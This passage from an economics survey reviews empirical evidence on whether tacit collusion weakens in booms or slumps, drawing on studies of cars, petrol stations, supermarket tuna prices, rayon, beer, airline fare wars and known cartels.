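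### Later work on collusion between carmakers

The strongest challenge to Bresnahan's result concerns its mathematical assumptions that buyers' tastes are spread evenly, that costs rise with quality along a particular curve, and that a car competes directly only with the next one up and the next one down in quality. When the last assumption was loosened, competition still fit 1955 best and collusion still fit the other two years best. But UBC Blogs' *The 1955 automobile price war?* reports that the economist David Rapson later reexamined the episode with methods that need fewer assumptions, and argued that Bresnahan's conclusion may be wrong.

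Economists have since developed more flexible ways to study the industry, notably the framework for estimating demand and costs in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 1995). Studies of other periods show no simple pattern. *Interdependent Pricing and Markup Behavior* (Berndt, Friedlaender and Chiang, 1990) found that in booms, markups rose at GM and Ford but fell at Chrysler. If all three had been cutting prices together to protect an agreement, their markups should have moved the same way.

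*Empirical Evidence for Collusion in the U.S. Auto Market?* applies a repeated-game model to the years before, during and after Japan's agreed limits on its car exports. If a 1% price rise reduces car sales by about 1%, only GM and Ford could have colluded before and during the limits, and no companies could have colluded afterwards. For South Korea's new-car market, *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) rejects collusion on prices. The data fit better if each parent company sets the prices of all its brands together and competes with the other companies.

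## Petrol stations and supermarkets: peaks that sellers can foresee

Nobody can be sure whether the carmakers of 1955 expected their boom to last. Seasonal demand removes most of that doubt. Americans buy more petrol in summer and more canned tuna in Lent, the weeks before Easter when many Christians give up meat, and sellers know this. An economist can therefore estimate what sellers expected and compare months with the same sales but different expected future sales.

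The calendar also helps to separate cause from effect, because the date of Easter doesn't depend on food prices. High sales are a less reliable sign of a demand peak, since a low price can itself produce them. Nevo and Hatzitaskos (2005), in *Why Does the Average Price of Tuna Fall During Lent?*, point out this problem in an earlier study of food prices by James MacDonald, who identified demand peaks by unusually high sales.

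### Petrol margins and next month's demand

Suppose two petrol stations each sell 50,000 gallons a month, and either could take all the other's customers for a month by undercutting it. Undercutting would cost that station later profits worth $5,000 today. It would gain 50,000 times the margin per gallon, so the two stations can sustain a margin of up to 10 cents. The table shows how that limit changes.

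| Situation | Gallons each station sells now | Value today of the profits a cheat would lose | Highest margin the stations can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 50,000 | $5,000 | 10 cents |
| Demand is high now | 55,000 | $5,000 | 9.1 cents |
| Stations expect higher demand | 50,000 | $5,500 | 11 cents |
| Stations expect a higher wholesale price | 50,000 | $4,500 | 9 cents |

As in Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, colluding stations can charge more today if they expect demand to rise. An expected rise in the wholesale price has the opposite effect because colluding later would earn them less. If the stations competed and priced at cost, neither forecast would affect today's margin.

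Borenstein and Shepard (1993), in *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, looked for both effects in data on sales, retail prices and wholesale prices from 59 cities over 72 months. Holding current demand and the current wholesale price constant, they found that the retail margin was about 3.7% higher when expected demand for the next month was 10% higher, and about 3.7% lower when the next month's wholesale price was 10% higher. The published version (1996) covers 43 cities over 72 months and reports effects in the same directions.

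These amounts are small, since 3.7% of a margin of 10 cents a gallon is less than half a cent. Even so, the demand effect looks too large for the simplest version of the theory. If profits are steady and a price war would last forever, next month accounts for a share 1 − δ of what a cheat would lose, where δ is the monthly discount factor. With δ at 0.99, that share is 1%, so 10% more profit next month should raise today's margin by only about 0.1%.

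At least two things could explain the gap. A good forecast for next month may come with good forecasts for many later months, as in a fast-growing city. Or the stations may expect any price war to be short. If it would last three months, next month accounts for about a third of the loss, which is close to the measured effect. A threat that mild would deter cheating only among a handful of stations, but a driver may have only that many to choose from.

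### Stocks, loyal customers and slow pump prices

Even without collusion, a seller who expects strong demand next month might store some petrol to sell then, which would raise today's price. The same seller would also hold petrol back before an increase in the wholesale price. Margins would then be higher ahead of cost increases, but Borenstein and Shepard found them lower.

Customer loyalty does not explain why margins were higher before busy months. If drivers tend to return to the same station, a station that expects a busy month should charge less beforehand to win them over. *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets* rejects both stocks and loyalty as explanations.

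Slow adjustment of prices is a more serious rival explanation, at least for the cost result. *Do Gasoline Prices Respond Asymmetrically to Crude Oil Price Changes?* (1992) found that pump prices follow crude oil up faster than they follow it down. Suppose the wholesale price falls by 4 cents every month, and stations set the pump price 10 cents above last month's wholesale price. Their margin is then 14 cents for as long as the fall continues. Margins will be high when further cost reductions are expected, as the collusion theory predicts, even though the stations are only slow to adjust. To rule this out, a study has to control for wholesale prices in earlier months as well as the current one.

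Slow adjustment of pump prices is a weaker objection to the demand result. If wholesale prices climb in the months before summer, pump prices that lag behind them would squeeze margins just when stations expect demand to grow, but Borenstein and Shepard found that margins were wider at such times.

Slow adjustment may be partly a result of weak competition. In *Sticky Prices, Inventories, and Market Power in Wholesale Gasoline Markets* (1996), Borenstein and Shepard show that wholesale prices will lag behind crude oil prices if refiners find it costly to change their output and stocks. Market power slows the adjustment further. Houde (2010), in a survey of petrol retailing, reports that wholesale prices account for more than half of the difference in speed between price rises and price falls at the pump. Economists have attributed the rest, which arises at the stations, either to tacit collusion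 or to drivers' limited knowledge of prices elsewhere. Houde notes that the difference is more common where a few retailers dominate the market, but either explanation could account for this pattern.

More detailed data make it easier to see petrol retailers coordinating. *Learning to Coordinate*, by Byrne and de Roos, follows every station in one city for 15 years. Over about three of those years, the dominant firms taught the market a new pricing pattern by changing their prices first, experimenting, and giving other firms obvious reference points to follow. Competition weakened and margins rose. The study makes tacit collusion in petrol more believable, but it doesn't test how collusion responds to demand. It also shows that margins can grow for years because firms get better at coordinating, and someone studying demand could mistake that growth for the effect of a good outlook for demand.

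### A Chicago supermarket chain

Supermarkets sell thousands of products with different seasons, so an economist can compare a product's own peak with the weeks when the whole store is busy. Rossi, Chevalier and Kashyap did this in *Why Don't Prices Rise During Periods of Peak Demand?* (2003), using seven and a half years of checkout records from Dominick's Finer Foods, which had about a quarter of the Chicago market. The records gave the price and quantity of each item sold each week, and a measure of what the chain had paid for it.

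They decided in advance when demand for each product should be high:

- tuna in Lent
- beer in hot weather, on the summer holidays and at Christmas
- cheese and snack crackers at Thanksgiving and Christmas
- oatmeal in cold weather.

They also included two kinds of soup and products without a season, such as painkillers and dish detergent. On average, a product's price fell when demand for that product peaked. Rossi and colleagues traced most of the fall to a cut in the chain's margin rather than to lower prices from its suppliers.

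They considered three types of explanation, which make different predictions about tuna.

| Explanation | Why prices fall when demand is high | Should tuna get cheaper in Lent? |
|---|---|---|
| Strained collusion between supermarket chains | Shoppers are spending more, so a chain has more to gain by undercutting the others | No, because total spending in the store hardly changes |
| Harder searching by shoppers | A long shopping list makes it worth comparing stores | No, for the same reason |
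| Loss leaders, meaning advertised bargains | A chain brings people in with a low price on something many of them want | Yes |

Elizabeth Warner and Robert Barsky had proposed the searching explanation after collecting four months of daily prices for eight items, including a toy, a bicycle and small appliances. Prices tended to fall at weekends and before Christmas, when the shops were full. Collusion that weakens when demand peaks would also fit that pattern. Neither explanation fits tuna, which was cheaper in Lent even though demand across the whole store was not at a peak.

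Rossi and colleagues favoured the loss-leader explanation for two further reasons. Buyers of a product did not seem to become more price-sensitive overall when demand for it peaked, and the chain was more likely to advertise a product at its peak. They relied on a model by Rajiv Lal and Carmen Matutes in which shoppers learn a store's prices only when they arrive. Once shoppers have made the trip, the store can charge the most they are willing to pay. Shoppers know this, so they stay at home unless the store commits itself to a low price by advertising it. The store has to pay for each item it advertises.

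The store does best to discount an item in high demand. Suppose a trip costs a shopper $3 in time and fuel, and the shopper would pay up to 80 cents for a can of tuna. If the shopper wants only one can, the store couldn't make the trip worthwhile even by giving it away. If the shopper wants five cans for Lent, a price of 20 cents is 60 cents below what the shopper would pay for each can, and the total saving of $3 just covers the trip.

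The Lent test is evidence against collusion between chains over the whole basket of groceries. It is much less informative about collusion between tuna canners, whose sales do jump in Lent. Rossi and colleagues focused on the chains because retail prices seemed to fall more than wholesale prices.

### Cheaper prices or cheaper tuna

Buyers can pay a lower average price for tuna even if no individual price changes. If light tuna costs 13 cents an ounce and white tuna costs 26 cents, buyers who take equal amounts of each pay 19.5 cents on average. If light tuna's share rises to three quarters, the average falls by a sixth, to 16.25 cents.

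Nevo and Hatzitaskos argued that much of the seasonal fall in prices came from switching of this kind. Rossi and colleagues had weighted each item by how much of it people bought that week, so a move to cheaper items lowered their index. Nevo and Hatzitaskos used the same Dominick's data to calculate a second index that kept each item's weight constant. The table restates some of their estimates as percentages of each product's average sales or price.

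| Product and peak | Quantity sold | Average price paid | Price with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna, Lent | +65% | −12% | −3% |
| Beer, Fourth of July | +57% | −6% | −1% |
| Cheese, Christmas | +62% | −8% | −4% |
| Snack crackers, Thanksgiving | +40% | −6% | −6% |
| Snack crackers, Christmas | +75% | −11% | −8% |

For tuna and beer, most of the fall in price disappears once the weights are fixed, and what remains for beer is too small to distinguish from zero. Snack crackers are the exception, because their prices fell by nearly as much as the average price paid. But crackers peak at Thanksgiving and Christmas, when the whole store is busy, so all three explanations predict a lower price.

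White tuna, the more expensive kind, made up 21% of tuna sales outside Lent and 12% during it. That shift alone lowers the average price by a little over 1 cent an ounce, most of the gap between the two indices. Meanwhile, two Chicken of the Sea light tuna products went from about 15% of sales to 41%. Their prices fell by only about 2 cents a can, which could easily be chance, and the chain didn't promote them more often. Most of the products that clearly got cheaper or had more promotion in Lent were losing market share. This is odd if the chain was using tuna to bring in shoppers, because it would presumably have discounted the tuna they had come for.

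Nevo and Hatzitaskos suggest that people buy for a different purpose at a peak. Tuna for a casserole may not need to be as good as tuna for a salad, and other people will drink most of the beer that a guest takes to a Fourth of July party. The households that buy more tuna in Lent may also prefer cheap brands or watch prices more closely.

To test this, they estimated how sales of each can responded to its price and to promotion. In their basic estimates, sales responded about one and a half times as strongly to price in Lent as at other times. When they used wholesale prices to correct for promotions that the data might have missed, the figure rose to more than four times. Both estimates show a stronger response in Lent, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Promotion was no more effective in Lent, and in the corrected estimates it was less effective. Under the loss-leader theory,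 it should be more effective then, because an advertisement for tuna should bring in more people when more people want tuna.

The discount was also small for one meant to change where people shop. With fixed weights, the price of a six-ounce can fell by about 3 cents, so a household that bought five cans saved about 15 cents.

A defender of loss leaders could reply that fixed weights hide the bargains. If a store sells one brand at half price for a week, shoppers rush to buy it, but an index that gives the brand its usual small weight hardly moves. Rossi and colleagues had defended their own index by arguing that brands are close substitutes, so what matters is the price people pay. Chevalier and Kashyap (2011) later built a model on the same idea in *Best Prices*. In their model, some customers always buy one brand while others wait for whatever is cheapest, so stores keep regular prices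 steady for long periods and hold frequent short sales. This is a good reason to measure the cost of groceries by the average price paid, but it gives little reason to treat that average as evidence of how sellers behave, because the average also falls if more bargain hunters turn up and the store changes nothing.

Watson (2012), in *Pricing Lower or Buying Cheaper?*, found that shoppers at one supermarket chain moved to lower-quality products, but that stores also cut prices, especially on products that were gaining market share. This pattern of price cuts fits the loss-leader explanation and is the opposite of what Nevo and Hatzitaskos found for tuna. A later version of their paper, *Why does the average price paid fall during high demand periods?*, concludes only that loss leaders are not the main explanation in its data.

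More than half of the fall in tuna's fixed-weight price in Lent came from lower wholesale prices, so strained collusion between canners could have caused some of it. But three of the seven products with clear price cuts in the Dominick's data were white tuna, which sold no better in Lent than at other times. That doesn't fit Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, in which firms all cut their prices together because demand for all of them is high. The wholesale figures are also unreliable, since they average current and past purchases and leave out some of the payments that manufacturers make to stores. Nevo and Hatzitaskos allow that strained collusion may play some part alongside the other effects.

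### Who turns up at the peak

Evidence from one chain in one city can't show what happens in shops generally. Lira (2006), in *Why do some prices in the retail sector drop when demand rises?*, found that monthly prices in Chile also fell at products' own demand peaks, and attributed this to loss leaders. Butters, Sacks and Seo (2025), in *Why Do Retail Prices Fall During Seasonal Demand Peaks?*, used a much larger national database of checkout records for widely sold products in dozens of categories. In the median category, seasonal demand varied by about 22%. Prices usually moved in the opposite direction, but only by about 1.5% on average.

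For most categories, Butters and colleagues found that demand peaks because more households buy the product at all, and that buyers are more price-sensitive at the peak. Their 2022 draft adds that the households that enter at the peak respond more to promotions. Prices fell for both advertised and unadvertised products, which the loss-leader theory does not easily explain. In *For the best season prices, Simon Professor Avery Haviv advises*, Haviv describes a similar result from several years of weekly household purchase records. Using soup as the example, he says that the people most likely to buy in high season are also more price-sensitive. His calculations account for what households already have at home, because those with a full cupboard can wait for a sale.

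A slight change in price sensitivity is enough to produce price movements this small. Suppose a store with no rivals pays 75 cents for an item, and a 1% price rise would reduce its sales by 4%. Its most profitable price is $1.00. If a 1% rise would instead reduce sales by 4.2%, the most profitable price is about 98.4 cents. Collusion can't explain this 1.6% cut, since the store has nobody to collude with; it comes entirely from customers becoming slightly more sensitive to price.

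Strained collusion would require a larger price cut from firms already at their limit. Those firms can't let their profits rise in a boom, so if sales go up by 22%, the margin has to fall by 18%. With a margin of a quarter of the price, which is typical of the Dominick's products other than beer, the price would fall by 4.5%, three times the average fall that Butters and colleagues measured. Firms a little short of their limit would need a smaller cut, so the comparison doesn't rule out some strain, but strain isn't needed to explain the grocery data.

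How far this undermines other evidence depends on the product. Builders can't easily switch to a cheaper kind of cement, so Rotemberg and Saloner's cement prices are largely free of the problem with tuna. Car buyers moved to smaller and cheaper models in 1955, so the average price paid would have fallen even if no carmaker had changed its price list. Bresnahan avoided this problem by analysing each model separately, and the official price index for new cars is meant to follow comparable cars. In either industry, though, a boom could bring in customers who are more careful about price than usual.

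The petrol results are harder to explain this way. Borenstein and Shepard held current demand constant, and the margin still depended on what stations could expect next month. Price-sensitive drivers who buy only in the busiest weeks might explain a low margin in those weeks, but not a high margin the month before.

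## Rayon, aluminium, beer, airlines and wide samples of manufacturers

A petrol station's margin is fairly easy to work out from its pump price and the wholesale price. For brewers and steelmakers, economists have to estimate cost along with collusion, or look for sharp falls in price and guess at the cause. Each method has produced evidence for both sides of the dispute.

### How economists estimate conduct

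The usual starting point is an equation for the price:

price = marginal cost + θ × slope of the demand curve × quantity

The slope is how far the price must fall to sell one more unit. θ, called the conduct parameter, is 0 if firms compete until price equals marginal cost and 1 if they charge what a monopolist would. Economists estimate the slope from data on buyers and marginal cost from input prices, and let θ vary with demand. If θ falls when demand is high, collusion is weaker in booms.

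In the earlier two-firm example with no costs and a discount factor of 0.55, the firms sell 8 units at a price of 8 in the slump, so θ is 1. In the boom they sell 18.6 units at 5.4, and θ is about 0.29.

The method gives wrong estimates if marginal cost changes with output and the economist doesn't allow for it. Suppose the same two firms always charge the full monopoly price, and their marginal cost is 2 in the slump but 6 in the boom, when they pay for overtime. They charge 9 in the slump and 15 in the boom. An economist who assumed a constant cost of 4 would estimate θ at 0.71 in the slump and 1.22 in the boom, and would wrongly conclude that collusion weakens in slumps. If marginal cost fell as output rose, the same assumption would make collusion appear to weaken in booms.

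### Rayon and steel

Scherer had cited rayon, steel and cement to support the view that slumps cause price wars. Rotemberg and Saloner thought the rayon and steel examples showed little. The evidence for rayon was mainly that its price fell during the Great Depression, when prices in general fell too. Scherer conceded that steel producers had mostly avoided widespread price cutting, even between 1958 and 1962, when they were using less than 65% of their capacity.

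In *The effects of anticipated and unanticipated demand movements on oligopoly conduct*, Gallet (1994) estimated conduct among American rayon producers in the 1930s. The producers coordinated more closely after large unexpected falls in demand, the opposite of what Green and Porter's model implies. They found it hardest to coordinate when they expected future profits to fall, as in Haltiwanger and Harrington's model.

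Coordination was also weak when producers expected future demand to be "low and rising", a result that is harder to place. Low future demand makes punishment milder, but rising demand should make it harsher, unless capacity is tight, as in Fabra's model. Gallet and Euzent count a later article on rayon, which Gallet co-wrote, as support for Rotemberg and Saloner. The dissertation's results depend more on the outlook for demand than on its current level.

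The 1930s were also an unusual decade for competition policy. Gallet (1997) found that rayon producers' market power declined steadily through the decade, but that the National Industrial Recovery Act increased it. This law let industries draw up joint codes of conduct from 1933 until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1935. The economy was recovering for much of the decade, so a decline in market power that had some other cause could be mistaken for an effect of rising demand.

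The result for steel favours the boom argument more directly. *Cyclical fluctuations and coordination in the US steel industry* (1997) finds that coordination tends to be weakest when total demand for steel is high and the supply of imports is low. Both conditions leave more business for American producers, which raises the gain from undercutting. But Gallet and Euzent cite Jonathan Baker's study of steel from 1933 to 1939 as support for Green and Porter.

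### Aluminium and beer

In *The Effects Of The Business Cycle On Oligopoly Coordination*, Rosenbaum and Yang tested Haltiwanger and Harrington's prediction on the American aluminium industry. They found that current prices and margins were higher when expected future demand was higher. This supports the view that collusion weakens when firms expect demand to fall, whether demand is high or low at the time. Storage could also explain the result, as it could for petrol, and is a more serious concern here because aluminium keeps indefinitely.

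Gallet and Euzent studied American brewers using annual data from 1964 to 1992. They treated the part of demand that their equation could explain as visible to brewers, and the rest as an unseen shock. They found that brewers competed harder after a large unseen fall in demand, which fits Green and Porter, and when expected future profits were low, which fits Rotemberg and Saloner as well as Haltiwanger and Harrington. Brewers also competed harder when visible demand was low, which contradicts Rotemberg and Saloner and agrees with the folklore.

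Unseen shocks had a tiny effect, however. A fall counted as large if it exceeded 1.24 standard errors, which would happen in about three years out of 28 if the errors were normally distributed. Such a fall lowered θ by only 0.0038, on a scale where competition and full collusion are 1 apart.

The result for visible demand has two other possible explanations. First, Gallet and Euzent let marginal cost vary with wages and the prices of barley and corn, but not with output. If brewing an extra barrel costs more when breweries are busy, their estimates would make collusion look weaker in slumps even if it never changed, as in the overtime example. Second, the industry was consolidating while a growing adult population was raising demand for beer. The five largest brewers' share of the market rose from 39% in 1964 to 88% in 1992. Gallet and Euzent's equation for θ had no term for concentration,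 so an increase in market power that came from having fewer rivals could have shown up as an effect of higher demand.

The beer study's cost estimates are doubtful. A firm can use less of an input as its price rises, so the firm's costs should rise less and less steeply. The estimated costs don't behave this way, and any error in them carries over into θ. The study is weak evidence that collusion breaks down in slumps.

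### Fare wars and the economy

In *Causes and Consequences of Airline Fare Wars*, Morrison and Winston (1996) followed 487 American routes over 67 quarters, ending in 1995. They defined a fare war as starting in the quarter when a route's average fare fell by at least 20% and ending when the fare first rose by any amount. By this definition, the average fare war cut fares by about a third and lasted less than six months. Routes were in a fare war about 5% of the time.

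Airlines order aircraft years ahead, so Morrison and Winston compared national output with what an airline might have forecast two years earlier from the trend of the previous eleven years. Fare wars were more likely when output was either below or above the forecast. They estimate that if a route would otherwise have a 5% chance of being in a fare war in a given quarter, a shortfall of three percentage points raises that chance to about 13%, and an overshoot of the same size raises it to about 10%.

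The evidence gives some support to both sides, but more to the view that collusion breaks down in slumps. Morrison and Winston attribute the effect of a shortfall to idle seats, which fits Staiger and Wolak's model and the older view. They suggest that when growth is unexpectedly strong, airlines with too few flights may have to cut fares to compete with those that fly more often. This produces price cuts in good times, but through a different mechanism from Rotemberg and Saloner's.

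The statistical evidence is also limited, because the 32,629 observations cover only 67 quarters and all routes share the same national economy. Morrison and Winston warn that they may therefore have understated the uncertainty. In 1992, American Airlines introduced a simpler fare structure and fare wars broke out on nearly 35% of the routes, compared with the usual maximum of about 13%. The estimates might be quite different if this had happened in a better year for the economy.

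Entry had a much larger effect than the state of the economy. Southwest's arrival on the same hypothetical route would raise the chance of a fare war from 5% to about 34%. Some of these wars probably happened because a cheaper competitor arrived on a route where the airlines had no agreement to break.

### Why a firm in financial trouble cheats

An airline close to bankruptcy has a reason to cut fares that is separate from the overall state of the economy. *Firm Financial Condition and Airline Price Wars* (Busse, 2002) studied 14 major American airlines from 1985 to 1992 and found that those in worse financial condition were more likely to start price wars, especially if they had a lot of debt. Other airlines were more likely to join a war if more of their traffic was on routes the instigator also served.

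Financial distress works like a lower discount factor, because a firm's owners gain nothing from future collusion if the firm fails first. Suppose an airline's owners value a dollar of profit next quarter at 98 cents today, but the airline has a one in five chance of failing each quarter. A dollar of next quarter's profit should then be worth only 0.98 × 0.8, or about 78 cents, to them. Five equal firms need a discount factor of at least 0.8 to hold the monopoly price, so this airline would undercut the others even though its owners are as patient as anyone else.

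A debt that falls due soon can have a stronger effect. Suppose two firms each earn 50 a quarter by colluding, and one of them must repay 60 this quarter and can't borrow. If it keeps to the agreement, it defaults and its owners lose the company. If it undercuts its rival, it earns almost 100, repays the loan and has nearly 40 left for the price war that follows. No threat of later punishment will deter it, because its owners lose all later profits if it defaults now.

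This supports the older view better than fixed costs alone do. Recessions push more firms into distress, and US airlines lost nearly $13 billion between 1990 and 1993. But Busse's result concerns the finances of individual airlines, so an airline that borrowed too much could start a price war even in a boom, and a deep slump need not cause one in an industry with little debt.

Formal bankruptcy had less consistent effects. Morrison and Winston found that fare wars were more likely on routes served by TWA during its bankruptcy and Continental during its first bankruptcy, but less likely on routes served by America West, Pan Am or Continental during its second. They suggest that the carriers in the latter group had such poor reputations that rivals could ignore their fare cuts. Bankruptcy protection also suspends most payments to creditors, which eases the need for cash that drove the firm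 to cheat. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2011) therefore analyses distress and bankruptcy separately. It treats an airline's choice of fares and service quality as a trade-off between cash now and revenue later.

Distress can even raise prices. *Industry Structure and Pricing Over the Business Cycle* (Spiegel and Stahl, 2014) describes work by Judith Chevalier and David Scharfstein on American supermarkets. In a slump, supermarkets that are short of cash stop using low prices to win loyal customers and charge their existing customers more. These firms are impatient too. Whether impatience lowers or raises prices depends on whether a firm can raise cash faster by taking a rival's customers or by charging its existing customers more.

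### Twenty industries compared

To test the explanation across industries, Rotemberg and Saloner also compared 20 broad groups of American manufacturers, using annual data from 1947 to 1978. They correlated each group's employment with its real product wage, the hourly wage divided by the price of what the industry makes. If an extra hour of work always adds the same amount of output, a rise in this ratio means the price has fallen relative to the cost of labour. A positive correlation therefore suggests that firms cut their markups when business was good.

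The correlation was positive in seven of the ten industries with above-median concentration, including cars, electrical equipment and primary metals, but in only three of the ten below the median. A difference at least this large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time, or 4% if the three industries with correlations close to zero are left out.

The sample has only 20 industries, so a small change in one of them matters. If the correlation for transport equipment other than cars had been slightly negative instead of 0.02, the chance figure would have risen from 9% to about 18%. Tobacco, one of the most concentrated industries, had the most negative correlation. Rotemberg and Saloner could answer that their theory doesn't predict a steady relationship with concentration, since a monopolist has no cheating to fear and usually raises its price in a boom. Printing,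 one of the three exceptions on the other side, looks unconcentrated nationally, although many newspapers have few local rivals.

The interpretation of the wage ratio is less secure. Firms often keep more workers than they need in a slump, so they can raise output early in the recovery without hiring many more. An extra unit may then cost little to make, and a lower price relative to wages wouldn't mean a lower markup. Rotemberg and Saloner thought labour was unlikely to become more productive as output rises, because firms tend to close their worst plants first in a slump. If they are right, the comparison supports the view that collusion breaks down in booms.

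### A search for price wars in 312 industries

Domowitz, Hubbard and Petersen (1986), in *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, used a much larger sample of 312 American manufacturing industries, with annual data from 1958 to 1981. They concentrated on the 57 that seemed most likely to collude, where the four largest firms made more than half the sales and the customers were mostly other businesses. Within this group, they looked separately at the industries with high margins.

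Domowitz and colleagues first worked out how large a price war should be. Suppose a 1% price rise reduces sales by 2%, and the industry is about as concentrated as one with three or four equal firms. If its firms stopped acting as a monopoly and competed in output, the price would fall by about 40%. They found nothing close to this in 39 high-margin industries. Prices fell relative to those of other manufacturers in 15 of the industries in the recession year of 1970 and in ten in 1975, mostly by a few percent. Only corn milling and X-ray equipment had a relative fall of 20% or more in any year of the period. Cement's largest fall was 9%, in 1959, a year of expansion.

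Annual national averages would hide a price war that lasted a month or stayed within one region. Domowitz and colleagues reply that such wars would be too mild to deter cheating, though that depends on how patient the firms are. The more serious difficulty is that margins were low to begin with, and firms that barely collude have little to lose in a price war. Margins averaged 29% of sales in the 57 industries, compared with 25% for all makers of producer goods, and were closer to the level expected from ordinary competition in output than to the monopoly level.

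When manufacturers' use of their capacity rose by ten percentage points, price growth in high-margin industries slowed by about 1.3 points, after allowing for costs. Price growth in low-margin industries increased by about 1 point, though that estimate is imprecise. This fits Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, which applies only to colluding firms.

Measured margins still rose in booms, even in the high-margin industries, because measured unit costs fell faster than prices. Part of this rise probably comes from the fixed payroll that distorts such margins. But if marginal cost did fall in booms, prices could have fallen without any strain on collusion. Prices also adjusted more slowly in the high-margin industries, where about a third of one year's price change carried over into the next, compared with a sixth in the low-margin group. Domowitz and colleagues thought this slow adjustment might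 matter more than the response to demand. Their study gives weak support to the boom argument and almost none to outright price wars in booms or slumps.

Resende and Zeidan (2011), in *Tacit Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring in the Canadian Manufacturing Industry*, used monthly data on 30 narrowly defined industries from 1992 to 2009. They counted a price war as starting when the price, after allowing for input costs, fell by at least two standard deviations in a month. They tested whether the chance of a price war depended only on whether there had been one the month before, as an extension of Green and Porter's model implies. They found marginal support for this in the plastic bottle industry and none elsewhere.

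This evidence can't settle whether price wars come in booms or slumps, because it doesn't relate the wars to demand. The definition of a price war would also include some chance price changes. If monthly changes were purely random and normally distributed, about five of the 200 or so months would qualify.

### Markups across the economy

Research on markups in whole economies is just as divided. Spiegel and Stahl list studies of the United States, France and 14 industrial countries in which markups fall in booms. In the 14-country study, by Oliveira Martins and colleagues, markups fall most in concentrated industries, as Rotemberg and Saloner would expect. But Nekarda and Ramey revisited the American evidence in 2013 with newer data and methods and found that markups either rose or didn't respond after demand increased.

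Spiegel and Stahl suggest that the results conflict partly because firms enter and leave industries over the business cycle. They offer a theoretical model rather than an empirical test, and the firms in it never collude. An established firm sets its price first, and then a smaller rival decides whether to enter. Suppose the established firm can make 100 units and the rival 50, at no cost per unit, but the rival must pay 250 to operate. Buyers want 90 units at up to 8 each in a slump, and 110 units at up to 12 each in a boom.

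A price just below 5 keeps the rival out, because the rival could not cover its cost of 250. In the slump, the established firm earns about 450 at that price. If it charged 8 instead, the rival would slightly undercut it and sell 50 units, leaving the established firm to sell 40 units for 320. In the boom, keeping the rival out earns about 500, but charging 12 and selling the remaining 60 units earns 720. The firm therefore charges about 5 in the slump and 12 in the boom. The low price comes from one firm protecting its market, though an observer might mistake it for a cartel collapsing in a recession.

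The average relationship between markups and demand can't separate these explanations. Galeotti and Schiantarelli's study is more informative because it separates current from expected demand, using data on 19 sectors of the American economy from 1949 to 1987. According to Spiegel and Stahl, the study found that markups were lower when current demand was high and higher when expected future demand was high. The first result, taken alone, could arise because customers are more careful about prices in booms. The second matches what Borenstein and Shepard found in petrol, and customer loyalty doesn't explain it in either case.

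## Known cartels: when they formed and when they ended

Court records showed when the German cement cartel ended. Economists can use such dates for many cartels, taken from court cases or government registers of legal cartels, to check whether cartels tend to end in booms or slumps.

### How to measure a cartel's life

Most of these studies estimate a hazard, which is the chance that a cartel ends this year if it has survived until now. They compare cartels of the same age to estimate the hazard ratio, the number by which a condition such as a recession multiplies that chance. If a cartel has a 4% chance of ending in an ordinary year and recessions have a hazard ratio of 2, its chance in a recession year is 8%.

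*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of earlier research, puts the average life of a cartel at about five years, with many ending within a year and others lasting far longer. But economists can study only the cartels that someone discovered, and these may be unusual. Suppose half of all cartels would last one year and half would last nine, for an average of five. At any given time, nine out of ten active cartels would be long-lasting ones, so an authority that caught cartels at random would find ones that would have lasted 8.2 years on average if left alone. The short-lived cartels missing from the sample may include many that a sudden boom or slump destroyed.

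Raids cause a second problem, because if the authorities break up a cartel after eight years, nobody knows how long it would have lasted otherwise. Economists usually count it as having survived for at least eight years and then drop it from the sample. This works only if raids have nothing to do with how well the cartel was doing, and often they do. Both the United States and the European Union offer leniency to members who confess, and firms choose which cartels to report. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, give the example of Rhône-Poulenc, a French chemical company already in trouble over vitamins. It reported a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, that no longer had much effect on prices because a large producer refused to join. It did not report a profitable cartel in another chemical. Levenstein and Suslow therefore treat such a confession as a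 member's decision to leave, even though the authorities make the arrests.

It can also be hard to say when a cartel ended. Three makers of organic peroxides agreed that relations had become tense around 1992, but two thought one cartel had ended and another had begun, while the third thought the same cartel had worked badly for a time. Levenstein and Suslow date a cartel's end to when its members gave up trying to collude. Their method can detect a breakdown, but not the joint price cuts that Rotemberg and Saloner expect in booms.

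### Legal cartels

Raids do not distort the start and end dates of legal cartels. Suslow (2005), in *Cartel contract duration*, studied written agreements among international cartels between the world wars. The sample covers 71 cartel episodes in 45 industries from 1920 to 1939. The episodes lasted an average of 8.3 years, but the 28 that the Second World War did not cut short averaged 3.7 years.

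Suslow found that cartels did not last as long when their economic environment was more uncertain. According to Levenstein and Suslow, both upswings and downswings in the economy shortened cartels' lives, though the Great Depression and the war mattered more than anything else. Bernhardt and Rastad list this study among those that found collusion harder in downturns, but it found the same for upturns. Because the Depression and the war were so extreme and dominate the results, the study is also a poor guide to ordinary business cycles.

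Andrew Dick's study of legal American export cartels from 1918 to 1965 gives more support to the slump argument. Levenstein and Suslow report that these cartels were more likely to fail in downturns they could have anticipated, while unexpected changes made no significant difference. This fits Haltiwanger and Harrington's model better than Green and Porter's, in which price wars follow unexpected falls in demand. However, Dick measured the business cycle by export prices, which also fall when a cartel weakens, so weakening collusion may have caused some of the downturns.

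An analysis of another 54 international cartels, dating from 1888 to 1984, found instead that cartels ended sooner when demand grew faster, but the effect was unreliable and varied with the period and countries studied.

*Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) examines Finnish manufacturing from 1951 to 1990, when cartels were legal. Records often don't show whether an industry had a cartel in a particular year, so the paper uses a hidden Markov model, which estimates the missing years from the known ones and from how often cartels form and end. For example, if a cartel has a 95% chance of surviving each year and an industry without one has a 5% chance of forming one, then an industry that had a cartel in 1970 and 1972 has a more than 99% chance of having had one in 1971.

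Research on Finnish cartels found that they rarely ended once they had formed, and that by 1990 almost every manufacturing industry had one. So neither booms nor slumps can have ended many cartels over the four decades studied. But an agreement may survive on paper while prices fall, so the finding doesn't show that collusion was equally successful throughout.

### Modern illegal cartels

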